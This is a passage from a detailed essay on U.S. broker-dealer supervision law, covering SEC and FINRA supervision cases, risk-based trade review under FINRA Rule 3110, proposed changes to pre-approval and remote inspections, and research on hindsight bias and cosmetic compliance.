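This protection is narrow because Upton's argument depended on an unclear rule, and most supervision cases involve churning, theft or lies, which everyone in the business knows are forbidden. Kolar made a similar argument, saying he had no fair notice of the broad definition of "supervisor" that the SEC published in December 1992, a few months after his interview with Turner. The commissioners replied that the definition was consistent with *Trujillo* and that the charges against him ran until 1995 anyway. They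 also said the narrower test in the *Huff* concurrence had never been the SEC's position.

### Who hears these cases after Jarkesy

All the SEC cases above began before administrative law judges. When the commissioners review a judge's decision, they reach their own view of the evidence but give considerable weight to the judge's opinion about which witnesses were truthful. The accused can then go to a federal appeals court, as Upton did. FINRA's cases begin before its own hearing panels, like the one that decided the Cacace case in 2025, and can go on to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council and then to the SEC.

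Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it has been less certain whether the SEC can seek fines for poor supervision in its own administrative proceedings. The Supreme Court required a jury in that case mainly for two reasons. Civil penalties are meant to punish and deter, which makes them the kind of remedy that courts of law traditionally imposed, and the SEC's fraud charges closely resembled common-law fraud. A fine for poor supervision is plainly meant to punish and deter too, but whether the charge resembles a common-law claim depends on the disputed history of negligent supervision.

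The SEC gave Kolar a higher, "second-tier" penalty on the ground that his lapse "involved fraud", even though the fraud was Turner's. Kolar objected, and a supervisor facing the same penalty today could cite the SEC's reasoning as evidence that his case is close enough to fraud to need a jury.

The SEC might not be able to solve the problem by suing in federal court. Section 21(d)(3) of the Exchange Act lets it ask a court to fine people who have violated the Act or its rules, but Section 15(b)(4)(E) is worded as a reason for discipline and does not itself forbid anything. Someone sued only for poor supervision could argue that there was no violation to punish. If that argument succeeded and the right to a jury also applied, the SEC could only censure, suspend or bar individual supervisors in many contested cases. It could still seek fines in court under rules that impose duties, such as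 Regulation Best Interest's requirement for written procedures, but those duties fall mainly on firms.

Today Kolar could challenge his fine, but his suspension would probably stand. *Jarkesy* matters less to people who settle, because they give up the hearing and any jury.

In a jury trial, jurors would also weigh the evidence instead of an SEC judge. Kolar lost partly because the SEC judge did not believe that he had been only a fact finder for O'Neil. Jurors might have had more sympathy for a manager who followed his boss's instructions, or less sympathy after hearing from customers who had lost their savings.

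### What separated the cleared from the sanctioned

The size of the harm does not explain the outcomes of these cases. Dean Witter won even though Oberholzer churned the accounts of elderly women for years under its procedures. The supervisors who were cleared had also made mistakes. Peterson was slow to answer the compliance department and never called Svogar about the spring purchases.

The clearest difference is whether anyone looked beyond the suspect's own account. Kolar and Gorgia each had a detailed complaint from an outsider and took the word of the person it concerned. At Dean Witter, the compliance department questioned the manager above the representative, and when one manager's answer seemed inadequate, the analyst took it to his superior. The department's checks were not especially deep, but analysts could escalate answers that didn't satisfy them.

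It also helped if the supervisor had imposed some restriction. Peterson restricted the accounts, and the trading fell. Kolar's interview lasted most of a morning or afternoon but left Turner as free to sell the notes as before. A supervisor who cannot yet prove wrongdoing can still require approval for each trade while investigating, and the commissioners are unlikely to call that "virtually nothing".

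Position in the firm also mattered. Dean Witter could rely on its managers and Yancey could point to the people below him, whereas Kolar had taken charge of the interview himself and Gorgia was the named supervisor. Delegation seems to protect people who give a job to someone suitable and have no reason to think it isn't being done, but it gives little protection to the person who is ultimately assigned the job.

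These are only a few cases, and the SEC chose which ones to bring. The three clear defense wins, for Dean Witter, Peterson and Yancey, came from administrative law judges, while the commissioners ruled against Kolar and Gorgia. Commissioners have cleared people, including Trujillo, but a supervisor would be unwise to treat the judges' more lenient decisions as settled law.

The invented branch manager would do badly on almost any version of this comparison. He could not claim that the warnings looked clear only in hindsight, because he only had to open his exception reports to see them. His case would be much closer if he had opened the third report, called the customer and believed her when she said she was happy. The outcome would then probably depend on whether he accepted the same answer in the fourth and fifth months while her costs kept rising.

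## Must a supervisor review everything?

Supervisors only have to look closely at the trades most likely to break the rules, though the firm must put every trade through some kind of review. The hypothetical branch manager did not need to study each of his 300 daily trades, but he did need to open the exception reports. For a few kinds of item, such as written complaints, the firm must deal with each one.

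### What a firm may skip

FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to review all transactions, but under Supplementary Material .05, an explanatory note to the rule, a firm need not review each one in detail if it has a reasonably designed risk-based system, meaning one that gives it enough information to focus on the areas with "the greatest numbers and risks of violation."

The word "all" still matters, because a system can pick out only the trades it receives. If a firm buys a smaller rival and never connects the new branches to its software, those branches' trades are not even screened, and the relaxation would probably not help the firm.

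A firm's review of letters and emails must identify customer complaints, customers' instructions, any money or securities that arrive, and subjects that other rules require it to review. Supplementary Material .06 lets the firm decide how much else to review, based on the risks of its business. If it does not review all correspondence with customers before sending it, it must train its people in the procedures, document the training, and follow up to make sure they comply.

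A firm still cannot tell which of 50,000 emails contain complaints without checking them somehow. It might search for words like "unauthorized" and read a sample of the rest. The search would miss a customer who writes "I thought we had agreed to wait," so the sample is a useful check on the word list.

A principal may delegate some of the reading to staff without a securities license, but remains responsible for the result and should keep enough evidence to show "overall supervisory control". A principal who never asks what an assistant found in the emails has not met that responsibility, even if the assistant read them carefully.

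### What still needs individual attention

Sampling is not enough for some items:

- The firm must capture, acknowledge and respond to every written customer complaint.
- If its review turns up a trade that may involve insider trading or manipulation, it must promptly investigate that trade.
- Whenever it changes a customer's address or investment goals, it must confirm the change with the customer, notify her or follow up in some other way that it can document.
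- Under the current rules, a principal must approve most advertisements and other mass communications to retail customers before the firm uses them.

The requirement for address changes would have been useful at Reynolds in the 1950s, where the Chicago salesman changed a customer's address to his own. A false address can keep a customer from seeing her statements, so missing one address change can hide later misconduct, which missing one of 300 ordinary trades seldom does. For payments from a customer's account to someone else, the firm also needs a documented way to check with the customer, although it may use risk-based criteria to decide whether the instructions are genuine.

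### An illustration with 10,000 trades

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm handles 10,000 trades in a month, 20 of which are violations, and its supervisors have time to examine 500. Assume, generously, that they recognize every violation they examine.

If they choose the 500 at random, each violation has a 5 percent chance of being among them. With 20 violations, they find one on average. The chance that they find at least one is

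$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So in about one month out of three, the supervisors review 500 trades and find no violations. Finding none would be weak evidence that the firm is clean. They would need to review nearly 1,400 trades to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

Now suppose the firm first ranks the trades by risk, and 12 of the 20 violations fall in the top 500.

| Method | Hours at one minute per trade | Violations found | Violations missed |
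|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trades at random | about 8 | 1 on average | 19 on average |
| 500 highest-ranked trades | about 8 | 12 | 8 |
| All 10,000 trades | about 167 | 20 | 0 |

The ranking lets supervisors find twelve times as many violations in the same eight hours. If they chose trades at random, they would have to read 6,000 to expect the same result. But 488 of the 500 ranked trades they review are innocent, and eight violations go unreviewed.

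If a customer who lost money on one of those eight trades complains, a regulator could ask why nobody examined it. The firm can reasonably answer that the trade ranked below the top 500, if the ranking was sensible. Any firm that reviews only some of its trades will miss some violations, so judging firms only by their misses would undo the permission FINRA gave in .05. It would also reward luck, because a firm with a bad system, such as ranking trades alphabetically, might happen to catch 12 violations in a particular month.

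The eight missed violations are still evidence of how well the ranking works. If they all came from one office whose data never reached the software, or from elderly customers whose trades were too small to score highly, the firm has a design fault. If they have nothing in common, the firm may have run out of time to review them. The type of violation matters as well as the number, since FINRA's wording covers both "numbers and risks", so a ranking that caught 12 late forms but missed eight thefts would be hard to defend.

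The retired customer's account shows how a ranking can go wrong. A system that scored each trade by size would rank her representative's trades near the bottom, while one that ranked accounts by yearly costs would flag hers. The firm has to decide which kinds of misconduct it is looking for before it can define a high-risk trade.

Supervisors can test the ranking by reviewing some of the trades ranked as safe, but this can take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose they examine the top 400 trades, which contain 11 violations, and another 100 chosen at random from the remaining 9,600, which contain nine. They have only about a 9 percent chance of finding any of those nine. Even if they do this every month for a year, there is roughly a one in three chance that the random checks find none. A quicker test is to run the ranking on old trades that turned out to be violations and see how many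 land near the top. This covers only the kinds of violation the firm already knows about, so it is worth doing both.

Testing is also a legal duty, as the settlement described on Mondaq showed. FINRA has a separate rule on supervisory controls, Rule 3120, which *Regulatory Notice 14-10* introduced together with Rule 3110.

A low score does not excuse a supervisor from following up a red flag.

### How concentrated is the harm?

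A ranking helps only if violations are more common in some places than in others. The best-known evidence that they are comes from two FINRA economists. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), Qureshi and Sokobin tested whether a representative's public record predicts harm to customers. They used records from BrokerCheck, FINRA's free online database of representatives' employment, qualifications, complaints and discipline.

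The study followed 181,133 representatives who first registered in 2000 or later, until 2013. FINRA's data did not show who dealt with the public, so the sample included only people who had been registered in more than three states for at least half of their careers. A customer's complaint counted as harm only if it led to an award or to a settlement above a minimum, which was $10,000 at first and $15,000 from May 2009. Fewer than 1.5 percent of the representatives had any such complaint.

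The economists used a statistical model to estimate each representative's chance of a harmful complaint for each year, based on the previous year's record. They then ranked all 1,014,873 observations by estimated risk and divided them into fifths. If the records had no predictive value, each fifth would contain about 20 percent of the harm. The riskiest fifth had 55.5 percent of the cases and 55.7 percent of the money, while the safest fifth had 3.8 percent of the cases. When they tested the model on representatives it had not been fitted to, the riskiest fifth still had 55.3 percent.

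Past awards and settlements predicted future ones, as did unpaid judgments, recent bankruptcies, disciplinary and criminal events, more previous employers, and having worked at a firm that FINRA later expelled. Scores on licensing exams did not improve the predictions, but data on harm by coworkers at the same firm did, raising the riskiest fifth's share to 58.9 percent. The coworker data is probably more useful to a regulator choosing which firms to visit than to a firm choosing among its own people, who mostly have the same coworkers.

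The concentration looks less impressive given the number of false alarms. The whole sample had only 2,656 harmful observations, so even in the riskiest fifth, only about one representative in 140 had a harmful complaint in a given year. A firm that watched everyone with above-average predicted risk would cover 71 percent of the cases, but it would also watch about 176 harmless representative-years for each harmful one. That many false alarms seems acceptable if being watched only means that a supervisor looks more closely at someone's trades, but predicted risk would be a very poor basis for dismissing people.

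In the illustration, the top 5 percent of trades contained 60 percent of the violations. In the economists' model, the top 20 percent of observations contained 55 percent of the harm, so a firm should not expect representatives' records alone to work as well as the hypothetical ranking. But firms also have information that the model did not use, especially the trades themselves. Firms need that information for new representatives, who have no record to score.

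Qureshi and Sokobin acknowledge that they could study only detected harm. The retired customer trusts her representative and may never complain, and he would then count as harmless. If customers or firms are also quicker to suspect people with bad records, the data will make harm look more concentrated than it is.

SLCG Economic Consulting, which replicated the research, objects instead that the two economists excluded 85 percent of all brokers, including those most likely to have engaged in misconduct. The percentage looks right, since BrokerCheck covered more than 1.2 million current and former brokers. When SLCG applied the same narrow definition of harm to all brokers, it found much more widespread misconduct. This is a good reason not to quote 1.5 percent as the rate for the whole industry. It is less damaging to the finding that harm is concentrated, because other researchers have found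 something similar. Egan, Matvos and Seru, cited in Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), found that prior offenders were more than five times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct.

### How much can one supervisor cover?

Ranking reduces the number of trades a supervisor must examine, but someone still has to call the customers and question the representatives. Rule 3110 sets no maximum number of representatives or trades per supervisor. The closest thing to a limit is the presumption in Supplementary Material .03 against assigning one on-site principal to several supervisory offices.

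FINRA bases the presumption on the principal's duty to be physically present at each office "on a regular and routine basis". A firm that wants an exception must weigh several factors besides his capacity and time:

- whether his experience and training suit him to supervise each office
- whether he also sells securities to his own customers
- whether the offices are close enough together for him to be at each one regularly
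- what each office does, including its size, the complexity of its products and its volume of business
- the disciplinary history of the people there and any other signs of misconduct

FINRA warns that it will scrutinize the firm's decision.

Suppose the invented firm wants its branch manager to run a second supervisory office, also with 20 representatives. He could not read every trade at both offices, because that would take ten hours a day, but with a good ranking he would not need to. If each office produced ten flagged accounts a month and each account took an hour, he would spend 20 hours a month on follow-up. The firm might then persuade FINRA that he could supervise both offices if they were in the same town and he had no customers of his own. Its case would be much weaker, however good its software was, if the second office were 200 miles away and he earned most of his income from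 selling.

The presumption is a rather blunt limit because it depends only on the number of offices. A manager with four representatives in each of two buildings triggers it, but a manager with 80 representatives in one building does not. If the manager with 80 were overloaded, FINRA could still argue that the firm's whole system was not reasonably designed. But FINRA would have to make that case, whereas the firm with two small offices must justify its arrangement from the start.

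### The proposal to end most pre-approval

The clearest exception to risk-based review is that a principal must approve retail communications in advance. A retail communication is a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, such as an advertisement or a newsletter. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to replace most of this requirement with a risk-based standard.

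The current rule already exempts from pre-approval posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. FINRA says it has become difficult to distinguish interactive posts from fixed ones, because a post that only its author can edit may still allow live comments. It also says firms struggle to apply pre-approval to text from AI tools, partly because the tools can produce so much so quickly.

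Under the proposal, each firm would specify in written procedures which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. A firm that did not require approval for everything would need the training, documentation and follow-up that .06 already requires for correspondence, and would have to keep evidence that it had carried out the procedures. Research reports for retail customers would still need a principal's review before use, and the ban on false or misleading statements would not change.

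FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the complexity of the product, the writer's experience, the use of performance figures, and any past problems with similar messages. An experienced representative's short post about an ordinary index fund might go out without prior approval, but a paid influencer's video showing past returns for a complicated product should not.

FINRA's data on the communications that firms must file with it indicate that pre-approval lets many faulty messages through. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so every filing should have passed a principal's review. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 filings that firms had already begun using and found that 10 percent did not fully comply. The rate was 24 percent for the 4,501 filings made before use, and 69 percent for those from firms in their first year. Some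 of the faults were only technical. The data do not settle whether a supervisor must review everything, because they do not show how many worse messages principals stopped. Customers would lose that protection if firms approved fewer messages in advance.

FINRA concedes that the change "may reduce oversight of some communications" but does not expect a material loss of investor protection. It reasons that principals would have more time for the riskier messages. The argument for ranking trades is the same, and both hold only if firms can tell which trades or messages are risky.

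Two comment letters support the proposal. Mannello, who supervises advertising, wants firms to be free to assign reviewers where they are most useful. Collins agrees with the approach but asks how firms should implement and document it. In *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*, written for a law firm's clients, Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters. Today, a firm can satisfy the approval requirement by having a principal approve the communication. Under the proposal, it would comply only if its whole framework was reasonable, which is harder to know in advance. A small firm with few advertisements might sensibly keep approving them all, which FINRA would allow.

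A related change would let firms file fund advertisements containing their own performance rankings within ten business days after first use instead of before. FINRA admits that investors could act on misleading information before anyone corrects it. In 2025 its staff took an average of 15 business days to review filings made after first use, so a misleading advertisement could run for about five weeks before FINRA objected. FINRA considers the risk low because only 176 of 1,315 of these filings, about 13 percent, were noncompliant.

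The approval requirement remains in force for now. Comments closed on September 11, 2026, and FINRA said in October that it was reviewing them and planned to file the proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide, so a decision could come as late as early 2028. The National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* reports that on October 15, 2026 the SEC approved a different amendment to the same rule, which lets firms show projected returns if they have procedures reasonably designed to limit them to suitable audiences.

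### Inspecting offices from a distance

Firms must also inspect their offices, and the dispute is over whether inspectors must visit in person. FINRA let firms inspect remotely during the pandemic if they applied the same standard of review as for a visit. If a remote inspection turned up signs of misconduct, the firm might have to follow up with an in-person visit, perhaps unannounced.

The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Supplementary Material .18* (2023) then allowed a voluntary three-year pilot for eligible firms. The pilot began in mid-2024 and runs until June 30, 2027, according to *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (Shaw, 2026). Participating firms must collect inspection data and send it to FINRA.

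FINRA (2026) announced in June that its board had approved a proposal to make remote inspections permanent. It said the proposal drew on the pilot data and reflected how people now work, and the board's chair said the package of changes would reduce unnecessary burdens and costs. The announcement included no figures from the pilot, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether remote inspectors find as much as on-site ones.

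ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Make Remote Inspections Permanent* (2026) quotes a critic, Michael Bixby, who called the move "disconcerting" because it creates "a huge gap in supervision", especially for people in small remote offices. His concern has some merit. An inspector can check account records and emails from anywhere, but a video call is unlikely to reveal blank forms with customers' signatures in a desk drawer. The SEC's case against NYLIFE Securities concerned this kind of small office. However, a firm could use what it saves on travel to inspect its risky offices more often.

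The same board meeting approved a proposal that adds to Bixby's concern. Some workplaces, such as a representative's home where he meets no customers and handles no money, do not count as branches. FINRA currently presumes that firms will inspect these non-branch locations at least every three years, and the board wants to lengthen that period. But under Supplementary Material .12, firms should be "especially diligent" about non-branch locations where representatives do securities business. A firm could reconcile the two by inspecting quiet locations less often and suspicious ones more often, which is risk-based review again. But if it inspects a location remotely and also less often, it depends heavily on its software to detect problems there.

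ThinkAdvisor reported in June that FINRA had already filed the remote-inspection proposal with the SEC. As of its October 12 agenda, however, FINRA was still preparing the filing and expected to submit it by the end of the year. If it files in December and the SEC takes its full 240 days, the pilot will expire before the SEC decides.

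## Does the standard improve supervision or only paperwork?

Risk-based review and remote inspections leave more to firms' judgment, and customers benefit only if firms use that judgment to supervise well. A firm can instead respond to a "reasonably designed" standard by producing documents that will look good in an investigation. Which response a firm chooses depends largely on whether regulators can tell real supervision from paperwork and whether they reward it, and some critics doubt both.

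### Did the SEC take back the bargain?

According to Catalano, Congress offered in 1964 to spare firms from discipline if they supervised properly, and the SEC withdrew that offer within five years. He starts with *F. S. Johns* (1966). The president of a securities dealer and several associates had fraudulently sold shares in a company they had organized. To support the price, the president persuaded the head trader at another firm to publish quotations well above what the trader paid or received for the shares. Nobody else at the trader's firm, which had about 100 employees, was involved. The SEC still held that the firm's failure of supervision "made it a participant" and suspended it from the NASD for 60 days.

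The case arose before the 1964 amendments, so the SEC could reach the trader only through his firm and still needed the theory from *Reynolds*. On its own, the decision shows little more than the SEC applying the law in force at the time of the conduct. Catalano has better evidence in *Paine Webber* three years later, where the commissioners wrote in a footnote that the new provision had in substance codified their earlier decisions. This let them apply the demand for "utmost vigilance" under the new statute. Owens, who had explained the defense to Chicago bond dealers, joined both opinions.

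Catalano thinks this removed most of the extra reward for good supervision. In hindsight, an investigator can find a faint warning before almost any violation, so a firm that must respond to every one can rarely be sure of its defense. Individuals are no better off, because the commissioners said in *Trujillo* that a manager "of any stripe" must respond reasonably to indications of wrongdoing, whatever the firm's procedures required of him. Catalano infers that written duties only give the SEC a second way to find fault with supervisors, which gives them a reason not to accept such duties.

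Catalano also argues that the SEC moved the main responsibility from firms to individuals. In 1990 the head of its enforcement division wrote that individual supervisors, not firms, were the real base of the supervisory pyramid. Catalano's most striking example is Salomon Brothers. In February 1991 the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes and limited each bidder to 35 percent. Salomon's head government trader bid the maximum, $3.15 billion, for the firm and entered two more bids of that size in customers' names, for a total of 105 percent of the issue.

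Four senior executives learned of one false bid in April and agreed that the firm should tell the government, but nobody did so until August. Nobody investigated the trader or restricted his bidding, and each executive later said that this had been someone else's job. Catalano attributes this confusion to making individuals, rather than the firm, responsible for supervision.

But Salomon is an awkward example for him. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures that could reasonably have caught the violations, so the case is not evidence that it ignored good ones. The penalties were also heavy. The chief executive paid a $100,000 fine, and Salomon and its parent company agreed to pay $290 million to settle the government's claims, though those claims concerned the fraud and false records rather than supervision.

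Schapiro, speaking for herself, defended the SEC's approach in a 1993 speech. She thought responsibility had to follow a person's actual ability to respond to misconduct, because a simpler test would let some supervisors avoid liability because of their titles and make others liable only because of theirs. She said the person must have real power to respond and must know, or have reason to know, that responding is their job. She did not think the SEC would let firms use compliance officers as "sacrificial lambs", or that the standard was strict enough to discourage compliance officers from getting involved.

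Schapiro had no data on that last point, and Catalano has only a little. He cites a survey by a compliance officers' association in which 70 percent of respondents thought their firm's compliance function was under-resourced, and 25 percent said they could not address weaknesses and raise concerns with senior management. These answers fit his theory, but compliance officers have an interest in larger compliance budgets, and firms might underspend for reasons unrelated to the SEC's doctrine. Catalano also reports that firms appointed chief compliance officers, hired surveillance analysts and built exception reports over the same decades, largely because of the industry's own rules. Firm-wide supervision therefore grew during the period when he thinks the SEC's doctrine was holding it back, though it might have grown faster without the doctrine.

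I think Schapiro has the better argument about who should count as a supervisor, and Catalano about the weakness of the reward. The SEC has recently moved somewhat toward Catalano on individual liability. In a 2018 decision upholding FINRA's sanctions on a chief compliance officer, the commissioners asked why FINRA had not charged his firm, and said that holding the firm liable rather than the individual may be more appropriate in some cases.

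### Law made through settlements

The SEC developed much of this doctrine in cases that nobody contested, such as *Reynolds* and *Sutro*. In *Reynolds* the accused consented to SEC staff helping to prepare the commissioners' opinion. The broad definition of a supervisor comes from the Salomon report, which the SEC issued along with a settled order. Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer discussed in the report, was not charged. He consented to its publication without admitting or denying anything in it, so nobody had a reason to dispute the definition.

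An SEC commissioner criticized the report within days. Roberts (1992), in *Failure to Supervise Liability for Legal and Compliance Personnel*, supported the report and hoped it would bring clearer guidance, but found that its wording differed from Schapiro's test in *Huff*, which required both "the authority and the responsibility" to exercise control. Under the report, any one of responsibility, ability or authority could be enough. A footnote presented the two as consistent, but Roberts thought it was partly inconsistent with the sentence it explained. He attributed the inconsistency to the number of people involved in the drafting.

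The choice between "and" and "or" could determine whether compliance staff count as supervisors. An analyst at head office who can telephone a regional manager has some ability to affect a representative's conduct but no authority over the representative. She would probably not be a supervisor under Schapiro's test but might be under the report's.

*Huff* shows how hard the law was to predict. Arthur Huff joined PaineWebber's compliance department in 1979 and inherited the file on a Miami salesman who was defrauding customers. Compliance staff had already noticed that several of the salesman's accounts shared addresses and accepted an explanation. The next year, after the firm could not find a customer's account in its records, Huff examined 25 of the salesman's other accounts and found losses in 24 of them, totaling $7.6 million. He recommended dismissing the salesman, and the firm refused.

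An SEC judge ruled against Huff in 1987. In 1991 all four commissioners voted to clear him, but for different reasons. Two, including Roberts, thought he had acted reasonably and did not decide whether he was a supervisor. The other two decided only that he was not a supervisor. Roberts later said it was difficult to make much sense of the case with two such different opinions. Catalano, who worked with Huff while the case was pending, is understandably critical too.

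Huff was cleared almost twelve years after he took over the file, and few people would choose to wait that long. Suppose the SEC's staff offer a manager a settlement with a $20,000 fine and a suspension that costs him $30,000 in pay, while a hearing would cost him $150,000 in legal fees. If he cannot recover the fees, settling is $100,000 cheaper even if he is certain to win. He might still fight to protect his reputation, but a weak case can end in a settled order because settling costs so much less.

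*Trujillo* shows how contesting a charge can change the outcome. The branch manager and the firm settled, but the manager's assistant, Louis Trujillo, fought the charge. The fuller record showed that he had spent more than 60 percent of his time reviewing the salesman's activity and had reported him to head office. When the firm finally dismissed the salesman, he told Trujillo, "You did this to me." The commissioners cleared Trujillo, and Schapiro noted that this was one of the few times they had authorized a case and then changed their minds after seeing more evidence. Had Trujillo settled, the SEC would have published an order finding that he had failed to supervise, and other firms would have studied it.

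A settlement legally binds only the people who agree to it, but firms that follow settled orders anyway at least get guidance sooner than they would from litigated decisions. The SEC also gives guidance in other ways. Its staff published answers to common questions about compliance officers' liability in 2013, and in *Kolar* the commissioners defended the broad definition of a supervisor against someone with a strong incentive to attack it.

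Schapiro accepted that the standard would sometimes be unclear and thought this unavoidable. Roberts said it was easier to decide whether someone had supervised reasonably than whether he was a supervisor at all. A branch manager knows he is a supervisor and can learn from decided cases to check a suspect's story, but a lawyer whom senior managers consult about a suspicious trade cannot be sure he is one. Roberts said it remained to be seen whether the Salomon report had made matters clearer or more confused. Seventeen years later, the two sides in the Urban case were still arguing over the definition of a supervisor, which suggests that the report had not clarified it enough.

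### Judging a precaution after the disaster

Someone has to apply the standard after a fraud has come to light. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment. Participants considered whether a city should take precautions against a winter flood, in a scenario based on a real accident on the Buffalo River.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first followed an administrative hearing before the winter and decided whether the city should hire people to tend a bridge. The second followed a trial after ice had destroyed the bridge and decided whether the city had been negligent not to hire them. The experts gave the same testimony both times. The third followed the same trial, but, as Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) explains, the judge warned them how hard it is to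 estimate the likelihood of something they know has happened.

A Temple Law School article reports that 24 percent of the first group thought the city should hire the bridge tenders, while 56.9 percent of the participants in the two trial groups thought it should have hired them. The trial groups also estimated that the flood had been more likely. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

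The effect can be larger when a group decides by majority. Suppose five commissioners vote on whether a manager should have taken an extra precaution, and each has the same chance of saying yes as a participant in the experiment. If they vote independently, the chance that at least three say yes is about 9 percent when they vote before the fraud and 63 percent when they vote after it. Real commissioners discuss cases, know the industry and have a detailed record, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size.

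*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors that could affect a supervision case. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, so an analyst's routine inquiry about an account later looks like a warning. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless, so a manager whose representative stole money looks like a bad manager before anyone has examined how he supervised.

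Schapiro's rule against hindsight is right, but the experiment suggests that telling people to follow it is not enough, because the judge's warning was a similar instruction. Written records from before the fraud are probably a better safeguard. If the March exception report listed an account, the log shows a call to the customer in April, and the manager restricted trading the same day, the commissioners have less room to guess what he knew.

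Ignoring the outcome altogether would also be a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have not systematically considered when an outcome is legitimate evidence of how good a decision was. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms supervise badly. In a given year, churning goes unnoticed at 10 percent of the bad firms and 2 percent of the good ones, which makes 2 bad firms and 1.6 good ones on average. The probability that a firm supervises badly, given that churning went unnoticed there, is

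$$\frac{2}{2 + 1.6} \approx 56\%$$

The outcome raises the probability that the firm supervised poorly from 20 percent to 56 percent, which is a good reason to investigate. But a judge who condemned every such firm on that evidence alone would be wrong 44 percent of the time. The outcome should also matter less once the judge has examined the firm's procedures and logs, because they show much more directly how it supervised.

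Some scholars want to correct for the bias by lowering the standard of care or requiring stronger proof of negligence. If the SEC had to meet a higher burden than "more likely than not", it would punish fewer careful supervisors, but it would also lose more cases against careless ones.

### Rewarding the look of compliance

Hindsight makes careful supervisors look careless, and a well-written manual can hide poor supervision. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec pointed out that U.S. law, in securities and many other fields, reduces the liability of organizations with internal compliance programs, although there was little evidence that the programs reduce misconduct. Firms can therefore reduce their liability with programs that mostly impress outsiders. As a result, misconduct is punished too lightly, and the money spent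 on the programs doesn't help customers.

Some firms in the securities industry fit her description. Catalano cites a 2020 notice in which SEC examiners described investment advisers with off-the-shelf manuals containing inaccurate information, compliance officers without enough authority, and procedures that nobody carried out. Examiners can therefore recognize some paper programs, but no one can tell from the notice how many they miss.

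Replacing the standard with strict liability, under which the firm is fined for every violation discovered regardless of its procedures, can backfire. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman explained why in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also exposes more of the misconduct that remains, and the firm is fined for what is exposed. If the second effect is larger, the firm saves money by not monitoring.

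Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's representatives commit ten violations a year, each costing customers $100,000. Outsiders, such as customers and regulators, discover 20 percent of them. The fine is $200,000 per discovered violation. The firm could spend $100,000 a year to monitor its representatives properly. This would cut the violations to six, of which outsiders would discover 1.2 on average and the firm another three. Or it could spend $20,000 on a program that exists only on paper and changes nothing.

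| | No monitoring | Real monitoring | Paper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Violations discovered | 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Customers' losses | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Firm's cost if it pays for every discovered violation | $400,000 | $940,000 | $420,000 |
| Firm's cost if any program excuses it | $400,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's cost if it pays only for violations outsiders discover | $400,000 | $340,000 | $420,000 |

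Real monitoring saves customers $400,000 and costs $100,000, so the firm ought to do it. But under strict liability, monitoring would leave the firm $540,000 worse off. A defense for firms that supervise removes this disincentive, as Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning suggests. If the regulator accepts any program at face value, however, the firm will choose one that exists only on paper, as Krawiec fears.

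Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how often regulators detect a paper program. If they reject it and impose the fines with probability *q*, its expected cost to the firm is $20,000 plus *q* times $400,000. Real monitoring costs $100,000, so it is cheaper only if *q* is above 20 percent. That rate does not seem hard to reach if examiners ask for a few months of exception reports and notes.

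Regulators must detect a larger share of paper programs if they also make mistakes about good ones. Suppose hindsight leads them to reject one in ten real monitoring programs. Because monitoring has uncovered 4.2 violations, each mistake costs the firm $840,000, and the average cost of real monitoring rises to $184,000. Regulators must now detect 41 percent of paper programs to make real monitoring the cheaper choice. Condemning careful firms in hindsight thus makes cosmetic compliance more attractive. Catalano makes a related complaint that, under the SEC's approach, procedures that uncover violations produce only liability.

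His own remedy, deferring to managers who acted rationally and in good faith, would give careful firms less to fear from hindsight. But regulators would find it harder to reject a paper program, since they would have to show that the managers had acted irrationally or in bad faith. A firm that knew its program did nothing would still fail the good-faith condition.

Arlen and Kraakman favored keeping firms liable but reducing the penalty for those that monitor, report and cooperate. The last row of the table shows a simple version, in which the firm pays nothing for violations that it finds and reports itself. Real monitoring is then the firm's cheapest choice, and the regulator does not have to judge the program. But if real monitoring cost $200,000, the firm would prefer to do nothing, even though monitoring would still save customers more than it cost.

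The law combines strict liability with a reasonable-supervision standard. Firms keep some of strict liability's incentive not to look too hard for violations, because the SEC and customers can still pursue a firm that supervised well. That incentive is weaker because the SEC usually holds back from pursuing such firms and FINRA can act before any violation occurs.

### Does closer supervision reduce misconduct?

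The table also shows why this is difficult to measure. Real monitoring cuts violations from 10 to 6, but the number discovered rises from 2 to 4.2. A researcher who counted disciplinary cases would conclude that monitoring had doubled the misconduct. Customer complaints are a better measure because they depend less on how hard the firm looks. In the example, violations discovered by outsiders fall from 2 to 1.2, the same 40 percent drop as in total violations. Complaints can also mislead, since a manager who calls customers about their costs may prompt some to complain.

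Differences in how well firms supervise could explain why coworkers' records improved Qureshi and Sokobin's predictions, but so could differences in hiring, pay or the products firms sell.

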